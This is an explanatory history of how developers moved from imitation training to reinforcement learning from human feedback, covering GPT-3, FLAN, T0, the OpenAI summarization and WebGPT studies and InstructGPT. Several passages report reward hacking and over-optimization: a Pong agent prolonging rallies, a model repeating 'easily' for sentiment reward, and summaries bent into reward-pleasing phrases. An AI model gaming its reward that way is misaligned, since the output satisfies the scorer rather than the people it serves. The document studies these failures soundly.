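# How language model developers moved from supervised imitation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, from InstructGPT to ChatGPT

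## Language models trained by imitation, up to 2021

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large ones. Developers first train the model to predict text from the web and from books, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Until 2022 this further training was mostly imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce example answers supplied by developers. Early that year OpenAI described models that had gone through an additional stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers that the model has written, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022,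 and the chatbot's success led other developers to adopt RLHF.

### Next-word prediction and GPT-3

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large corpus and cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words). They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the corpus. The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining involves no instructions, and a model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The best-known base model of the period was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web and most of the rest from other web pages and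 books.

Prediction on this scale teaches a model many things that nobody set out to teach it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) points out that many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers. A model that learns to predict those pages is in effect practicing question answering. But a question on the web is sometimes followed by another question instead of its answer.

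GPT-3 often continued a prompt instead of following the instruction in it. A user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) attributes this example to Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as "if this was text on a random webpage". A page with one such request may well be a list of them, so more requests are a reasonable prediction, and pretraining scores only predictions.

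*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives more examples of GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of answering it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French, about other characters. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options without indicating which was right. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they report that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half of the time. The model therefore often had the ability, but eliciting it reliably was difficult. Later base models still show the same tendency. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives an example from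 Meta's much newer Llama 3.1 405B. The base model correctly completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Lambert also notes that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of training data.

Users worked around the problem by writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the answer they wanted. The most systematic version put worked examples into the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no example ("zero-shot"), with one ("one-shot") and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The examples change only the text that the model continues, not its parameters. The first three tests below consist of factual questions, and LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage.

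| Accuracy of GPT-3 | No example | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

In LAMBADA, the right completion is always a single word that ends the sentence, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a base model spreads its probability over other continuations. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make the format clear. A single example lowered the score, perhaps because one is too few to reveal the pattern. With examples, accuracy nearly tripled on WebQuestions, where Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions or the style of their answers were unlike the pretraining text.

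Prompting took skill and broke easily. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that users could coax GPT-3 into performing tasks with "carefully engineered text prompts". Ouyang and colleagues needed a fair baseline for their own experiment, so two of them competed, each spending an hour with GPT-3, to find the best text to put before an instruction. Sanh and colleagues tested how much wording mattered by giving GPT-3 the same questions in ten wordings, using RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The wording that Brown and colleagues had published reached 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of about 53%, close to chance. This is only one dataset, and GPT-3 was weak on it to begin with, but the result fits the general experience of the time.

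### Supervised fine-tuning

The alternative to a cleverer prompt is to change the model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take the base model and go on training it on pairs, each made up of a prompt *x* and a demonstration *y*, which is an example of the desired answer and usually the work of a person. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the demonstration. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the quantity to maximize is the sum of their logarithms:

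log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A demonstration might pair the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the answer "Le chien court." If the model gives the three French words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.16, and each training step pushes that probability toward 1.

This is the pretraining objective applied to different text, but developers normally leave the prompt out of the sum. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course, they do this so that the model learns to respond to requests and not to produce them. The precaution is sensible for a model like GPT-3, which tended to add requests to a list.

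Supervised fine-tuning was routine well before GPT-3, though mostly for one task at a time, such as summarization. Brown and colleagues wrote that each new task typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and they worried that a large model trained on such narrow data would learn accidental patterns in it. Instruction tuning, which several groups tried in 2021, kept the same training objective but combined data from many tasks. Each task was phrased as an instruction with its answer, in the hope that the model would also follow instructions for tasks it hadn't been trained on.

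### FLAN and T0

Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested this at Google on a base model with 137 billion parameters in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They gathered 62 existing public datasets for tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, and grouped them into twelve clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned an entry into an instruction. Up to three of these reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging whether one was favorable. They fine-tuned the base model on these instructions and called the result FLAN.

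Wei and colleagues removed the whole cluster of datasets to which a test belonged and trained on the others, so a model tested on one translation dataset had not been trained on another. They repeated this with a fresh model for each cluster they wanted to test. When they tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed the paraphrasing datasets as well.

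FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt, and on 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples. These counts use the prompt template that did best on a separate development set. FLAN and GPT-3 were also built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is a cleaner test, and there too instruction tuning helped on most datasets. It did little for tasks that already resemble next-word prediction. FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, which mostly ask for the end of a sentence or paragraph.

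Wei and colleagues then found that adding task clusters to the training mixture raised the average score on held-out clusters, with no sign of leveling off at seven, although sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. A model trained without instructions, on either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the dataset's name, did substantially worse on unseen tasks, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. Instruction training improved performance on unseen tasks for models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for models of 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks may have used up all the capacity of the small models.

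T0, which Sanh and colleagues built at about the same time, casts doubt on that last explanation. T0 has 11 billion parameters, and a version with 3 billion also improved on unseen tasks. Sanh and colleagues thought two differences might explain this. Their base model had first learned to fill in missing words and then to continue text, and their prompts were more varied. Neither group ran an experiment to separate the effects of these two differences.

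To get varied prompts, Sanh and colleagues put out an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. They could write in any style that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task would understand. One prompt, for example, says that the user is an administrator of the question site Quora and wants to know whether to merge two questions. The researchers held out four types of task at once (natural language inference, pronoun reference, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word). They also excluded every dataset on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 from the training of their main model, T0. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Moving from one wording per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the eleven and narrowed the spread of scores between wordings on seven, so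 training on varied prompts also reduced the sensitivity to wording that had made GPT-3 awkward to use. Training on more datasets raised the median again but did not reliably narrow the spread.

The two papers make a good case that training by imitation carries over to types of task the model was not trained on, but most of the test tasks had short answers that a program could mark. On multiple-choice tests, T0 did not have to write an answer, because Sanh and colleagues took the listed option to which it gave the highest probability. The results are therefore weaker evidence for requests such as writing a letter or a story. In 2022, OpenAI's labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to both methods on requests from OpenAI's customers.

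### OpenAI's first instruction-following models

Meanwhile, OpenAI was paying people to write demonstrations. In January 2021, it released its first instruction-following models as a beta on the API that customers used for GPT-3. According to Ouyang and colleagues, these early versions learned only from demonstrations. The paid annotators, known as labelers, also had to write many of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably having learned that these did not work. Some of the prompts were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and some were based on the uses that people had named when they applied for access to the API.

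When OpenAI opened its API to everyone in supported countries in November 2021, it listed the "Instruct Series" among the past year's improvements, describing them as models that "adhere better to human instructions" (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI had trained these models by supervised fine-tuning and was already selling them a year before ChatGPT. Customers' prompts to these models became the main source of prompts for the InstructGPT experiment.

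### Copying answers and scoring them

Pretraining, FLAN, T0 and OpenAI's first Instruct models all use existing text as the training target. In reward-based training, the model instead writes its own answer to a prompt, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a person, an automatic check or, in RLHF, a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Brown and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that the prediction objective gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters, and they named learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning as promising next steps.

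Written side by side, with r(x, y) for the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the two aims are:

- Supervised fine-tuning: maximize log p(y | x), where *y* is a supplied demonstration.
- Reinforcement learning: maximize the average of r(x, y), where the model itself produces *y*.

Suppose the prompt is again the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model's own attempts include a decent short explanation and a list of further requests. Supervised fine-tuning ignores both attempts and raises the probability of the labeler's explanation, token by token. Its objective does not reward an equally good explanation in other words. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's attempts. In its simplest form, it uses the same kind of step as supervised fine-tuning to make an answer more likely, but multiplies that step by the answer's score minus the average score. The decent explanation scores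 above average and becomes more likely, while the list scores below average, so its multiplier is negative and it becomes less likely. This method doesn't need a person to write a model answer, but it does need a person or system that can recognize a good one.

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. If a base model almost never answers the question, there is little to reward. This is one reason developers usually run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and Lambert still describes the supervised stage as the foundation for what follows.

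One procedure falls between the two. The developer has the model write several answers to each prompt, scores them, keeps the best and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and counts it as the simplest form of preference optimization, the family of methods that train on people's choices between answers. The objective is the same as in imitation, but the model imitates the best of its own answers. In terms of the multiplier above, a selected answer gets one and a rejected answer gets zero, so training leaves out bad answers but does not directly make the model less likely to produce them. In 2022 OpenAI sold models trained partly in this way under the label FeedME, so "trained by imitation" can describe either a model that copied what people wrote or one that copied those of its own answers that people liked.

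## Experiments that set learned rewards against imitation, 2017 to 2021

Researchers developed methods for learning a reward from human comparisons on simulated robots and video games before applying them to language models. By the end of 2021, OpenAI had used this approach to train models to continue stories, summarize posts and articles, and answer questions with a web browser. OpenAI also trained models by imitation for summarization and question answering, which provides some direct evidence about which approach produced better results.

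### Robots and video games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensor data, and a simple formula would often reward behavior the programmer didn't want. Imitation needs no formula, but it does need a person who can demonstrate the task, which is difficult if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person who can't demonstrate a movement can often still tell which of two attempts looks better.

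The method ran three processes at once. An agent, the program that controls the robot or plays the game, acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward, as predicted by a neural network called the reward model. The system also showed a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent, and the person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model learned to predict these choices from all the comparisons so far. Since it scored everything else the agent did, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's activity.

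Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the real reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the agent learned a good deal in most games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the standard algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, and the human judges gave credit for any progress toward passing one. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the ranking on any one game is uncertain.

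The judges needed three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that one Atari run would cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and about $25 in computing. They also trained behaviors that had no built-in reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

One variation, in which the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, failed because the reward model learned only part of the goal and the agent exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A reward model is reliable only on behavior similar to the behavior it was trained on, and the agent's behavior changes during training. Researchers later encountered the same problem with language models.

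Christiano and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. They showed that a learned reward can replace a written one, but did not test whether it outperforms imitation. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues combined human demonstrations with comparisons. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained the agent on the demonstrations and then added them to the comparison data, assuming that a person's play was always better than the agent's.

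### From comparisons to scores

Although a score out of ten would carry more information than a comparison, Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's output changed.

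Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each answer, so the reward model has to recover scores from choices. Call the score of the answer that the labeler preferred r_w (for "winner") and the score of the other r_l (for "loser"). The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

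P(w beats l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_w) gives

P(w beats l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_w − r_l))) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between scores matters, as with chess ratings, and adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. This means maximizing the product of the probabilities, or equivalently minimizing the sum of their negative logarithms. For a single comparison, the quantity to minimize is

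loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

| Score gap, r_w − r_l | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the predicted chance of the labeler's choice. A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly therefore changes the scores a lot, while a pair that it already predicts correctly with confidence hardly changes them. Labelers also disagree. If 73% of them prefer the first of two answers, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores 1 point higher, so the size of the gap reflects how large a majority prefers it.

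Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted reward over each clip and assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four answers at once so that they didn't have to read a new prompt for every pair. They used the same exponential rule, with four terms in the denominator. The pairwise form of the rule became the usual one for language models.

### Continuing stories, and the KL penalty

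Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The language model took the place of the game-playing agent. Each token it wrote was an action, and the reward model scored the finished text. They trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm designed to keep each update to the model small.

In their first two tasks, the model added about a sentence to a book excerpt. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the number of choices brought no clear improvement. In 77% of cases, the model trained on human choices for happiness also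 beat one trained on an automatic sentiment score derived from Amazon reviews.

These results depended on keeping the model close to where it started. When the researchers trained a model on the automatic sentiment score without any restraint, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well and meant nothing. They therefore subtracted a cost from the reward:

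R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the price of moving away. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the cost is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It measures how far their probabilities differ and is zero only if they are identical. The training objective is thus to maximize

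average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, ρ)

The KL penalty keeps the model's output in the range where the reward model's scores are valid, and it discourages the model from repeating one high-scoring answer. In the story tasks, labelers judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

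In the best model, π*, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the penalized reward of an answer equals −β log(π/π*) + β log Z. Its average over the model's answers is −β KL(π, π*) + β log Z. The last term does not depend on the model π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is greatest when π equals π*.

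Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, about 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
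|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at β = 1 and to 1.59 at β = 0.5. A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts almost all the probability on C. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability however high its reward, which shows formally that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces.

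Imitation, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its demonstrations. Suppose that 60% of the people who write demonstrations give answer A, 30% give B and 10% give C. A model that imitates them perfectly will give the three answers in those proportions, even if all the demonstrators would judge C the best on reading it. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will give A and never C. To get C more often by imitation, the developer has to change the demonstrations, by finding better writers or discarding the weaker answers.

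In practice PPO only approaches the exact solution. For the automatic sentiment score, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best achievable reward at a given KL divergence. After two million practice continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, their model was still well short of that reward, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and to summarize Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Both tasks had human-written summaries that could serve as demonstrations, so Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on them by supervised fine-tuning. Labelers compared summaries of 1,024 texts from each source, with three labelers voting on each pair.

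| Share of texts on which labelers preferred the model trained on 60,000 comparisons to: | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| the model trained by imitation | 97% | 80% |
| the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows why the results in the first two are so strong. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. It lost to the even simpler method of copying the opening. It did have some skill in choosing what to copy. About 28% of its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post, but almost none did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

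Sentences copied from an article usually remain true. When Ziegler and colleagues checked summaries for accuracy, the copying model was accurate in 26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news. The model trained by imitation, which paraphrased and often mixed up names, was accurate in only 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Accuracy can't fully explain their preference for copying, however, because they also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labelers worked faster by using copying as a quick check of accuracy. The reward model had accurately learned the labelers' preferences, but these differed from the researchers' own. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only about 40% of the time, where chance would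 give 25%.

A programming error showed the same thing. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest-rated text while keeping its English fluent. The researchers had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. They were asleep while this happened and noticed the problem only when training ended.

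### Summaries that beat the demonstrations

A year later a largely overlapping team at OpenAI repeated the Reddit experiment with more care in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team put much of its effort into the labelers. It trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, kept those who met a standard of speed and agreement, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. On a test set the labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team also collected comparisons in large batches, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had collected them continuously during training, which made bad labeling hard to catch in time.

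Stiennon and colleagues followed the same three steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit users' own summaries, trained a reward model on a set of comparisons that grew to about 65,000, and used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against the reward model. The KL penalty now measured distance from the fine-tuned model instead of the base model.

Labelers preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. A reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%. When labelers instead graded summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the top grade to 45% of this model's summaries, 23% of the human-written ones and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size. The reward-trained models had learned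 to write longer summaries within the permitted 24 to 48 tokens, and length accounts for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's lead over imitation. With length held equal, labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The improvement carried over to news articles without further training. Labelers gave the larger reward-trained model's news summaries an average grade of 5.25, against 4.41 for the imitation model trained on the same Reddit posts and 5.40 for one trained on news summaries. The first three sentences of the article scored higher than all three models' summaries, at 6.23. The team checked this result by hand and mostly agreed with the labelers, because the news sites' own summaries often left out key points or added facts not in the article.

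Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why imitation might fall short. It penalizes an invented fact no more than an unusual synonym. It trains the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. And a model that has only learned to continue human text can perform worse when it has to continue its own.

The experiment is strong evidence that reward training improved on imitation of the available demonstrations. But those demonstrations were summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, while trained and supervised labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. A fair test would have paid the same labelers to spend the same time writing excellent summaries, then fine-tuned a model on them. The team acknowledged this but did not run the test because of the cost. The comparison of a small model with one ten times its size therefore mixes the effect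 of the method with the effect of better human data.

### Over-optimization and best-of-n selection

A reward model only approximates the labelers' judgment, and Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens when training relies on it too heavily, a problem called over-optimization. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but as the penalty weakened further, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with worse summaries.

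Extreme over-optimization is easy to recognize. The final models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting points, while an over-optimized one had reached 250. One Reddit user had summarized his post by saying that he was 28 and would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help. Over-optimized summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge and a roommate who collected rent, used nearly the same phrases. Each summary kept the gist of the post, but evidently also had the features that the reward model had learned to associate with good summaries. Even the final reward models favored longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the better version a higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people chose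 it about three-quarters of the time.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n selection, the model trained by imitation writes *n* answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Unlike rejection sampling, this changes no parameters, but the model has to write *n* times as much for every request. In the three-answer example with best-of-4, the user sees answer C whenever at least one of the four attempts is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Answer B appears 53% of the time and A 13%.

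Best-of-n also stays near the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence from that model as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for 64 samples and 5.2 for 512. When they compared best-of-n with PPO at the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, although PPO had moved much further from the starting model. Best-of-n has to repeat its search for every answer, while reinforcement learning does the search once, during training.

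### Which tasks favor comparisons

Two papers from December 2021 examined where imitation falls short and by how much. One, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), came from Anthropic, a company founded that year by former OpenAI staff. Askell, Bai and colleagues used models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters and trained each model in two ways on pairs of better and worse answers. One version learned to imitate the better answer, and the other learned to score both answers, using the pairwise loss described above. The researchers then tested whether each version could pick the better answer in new pairs. The imitation model's pick was the answer to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

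The scoring models did much better than imitation on three tasks in which quality comes in degrees, such as ranking the Reddit summaries, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On six tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally well. Askell and colleagues thought this was intuitive. When quality comes in degrees, imitation has to either discard all but the very best examples or learn from mediocre ones as well. This problem doesn't arise with programs that pass their tests. They added that imitation had an advantage on the code task because their models had already been trained on a great deal of Python.

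These experiments measured how well models recognize good answers, but the researchers did not train a model to write better ones. They expected results from reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with recognition. That is plausible, but over-optimization is a reason for doubt, because a reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs of answers and still fail on the strange answers a model produces when trained against it.

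They also looked for a way to reduce how much comparison data a developer has to buy. Before training the scoring models on the target task, they trained them on millions of pairs from public sources, such as more and less popular answers on the question site Stack Exchange. This extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters when they had only 500 pairs from the target task.

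### Three methods on one task

The most direct comparison of methods came from OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, then write a paragraph with references. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labelers supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of the whole process and about 21,500 comparisons between the model's answers. The demonstrations came first because a base model hasn't been trained to use the browser's commands.

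Using the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, Nakano and colleagues compared imitation alone, imitation followed by PPO, and imitation followed by best-of-64 selection. Labelers preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time. Adding PPO to best-of-64 brought little further benefit, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their best system. They suggested several possible reasons why PPO helped less. Best-of-64 lets the system visit many more websites and select the useful visits afterward, and PPO's settings are difficult to get right. The reward model had also trained mostly on answers from the other two methods, so PPO may have over-optimized it more easily.

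The researchers tuned how many times the imitation model trained on the demonstrations and how much randomness it used when generating text. This alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. With a less carefully tuned baseline, they would have reported a larger benefit from rewards.

More demonstrations would also have helped. Each doubling of their number raised the imitation model's predicted score by about 0.13, on the scale where a gap of 1 means a preference of 73%. The 58% preference for the PPO model over the imitation model corresponds to a gap of about 0.32, so if the trend continued, five or six times as many demonstrations would have matched what PPO added. This estimate extrapolates from predicted scores, and demonstrations of web research take skilled work.

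The best-of-64 results are harder to attribute to imitation alone. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. A model trained only to imitate people would not normally be preferred to them more than half the time. Nakano and colleagues allowed that it might be, slightly, if it makes fewer careless mistakes than any one demonstrator. That objection has some force because 56% is only modestly above half, but labelers also preferred best-of-64 to the imitation model 68% of the time, which shows that the reward model improved the answers.

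### What remained untested at the end of 2021

Each of these reward models had to learn a single standard, such as what makes a continuation cheerful, a summary faithful or an answer well supported. Users of a general model ask for poems, translations, code corrections and advice, often in the same conversation, and nobody had published a test of whether one reward model could rank answers across all of these. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 comparisons by letting people bring any text-based task to their models and compare two responses. But those models were guided only by a long prompt containing sample conversations, or by fine-tuning that reproduced the prompt's effect, and none had been trained on rewards.

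A wider range of requests also makes the labelers' judgments easier to dispute. Stiennon and colleagues considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, but still needed months of supervision to get labelers to apply the same standard. They warned that on tasks where people disagree about the right behavior, the researchers' own opinion would probably be the wrong standard. The summarization experiments had measured only summaries, so it was also unknown whether reward training on a mixture of requests would damage abilities that the labelers weren't judging.

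The question of cost was also open. No experiment had given imitation and comparisons equal amounts of equally skilled labor, and best-of-n selection, a simpler method than PPO, had outperformed it in WebGPT, the only study to compare the two on a task more complex than summarization. OpenAI addressed the question of breadth first, in the InstructGPT experiment.

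## The InstructGPT experiment, January to March 2022

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on March 4. They applied the three steps of the summarization work (supervised fine-tuning, a reward model, then PPO) to the whole range of customer requests, such as writing rap lyrics, listing science fiction books to read next or extracting the course titles from a table. Two of the researchers, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, said in Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that soon after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to customers, members of its alignment team, which works on getting models to do what people intend, thought of trying their methods on it. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on robots and video games, managed the team at the time and wrote the original proposal.

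The team trained three InstructGPT models, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company.

### Prompts and demonstrations

Most of the prompts came from customers using early Instruct models in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Labelers wrote the rest. A notice told the customers that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than about 200 from any one customer, and used different customers for training and testing.

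| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labelers wrote 89% of the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts, and many prompts reused the same instructions, which made the set less varied. A labeler would write an instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers would build several training prompts from it by picking different examples. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for labelers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. So the supervised model learned mainly from brief answers to tasks that labelers had made up, although the main test used only customers' prompts.

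The team trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, which developers normally take as a signal to stop. But its reward model scores and labeler ratings kept improving, so the team kept training and used the reward model to pick the final version. The probability the model gave to a demonstration, which imitation maximizes, was evidently a poor guide to what labelers liked.

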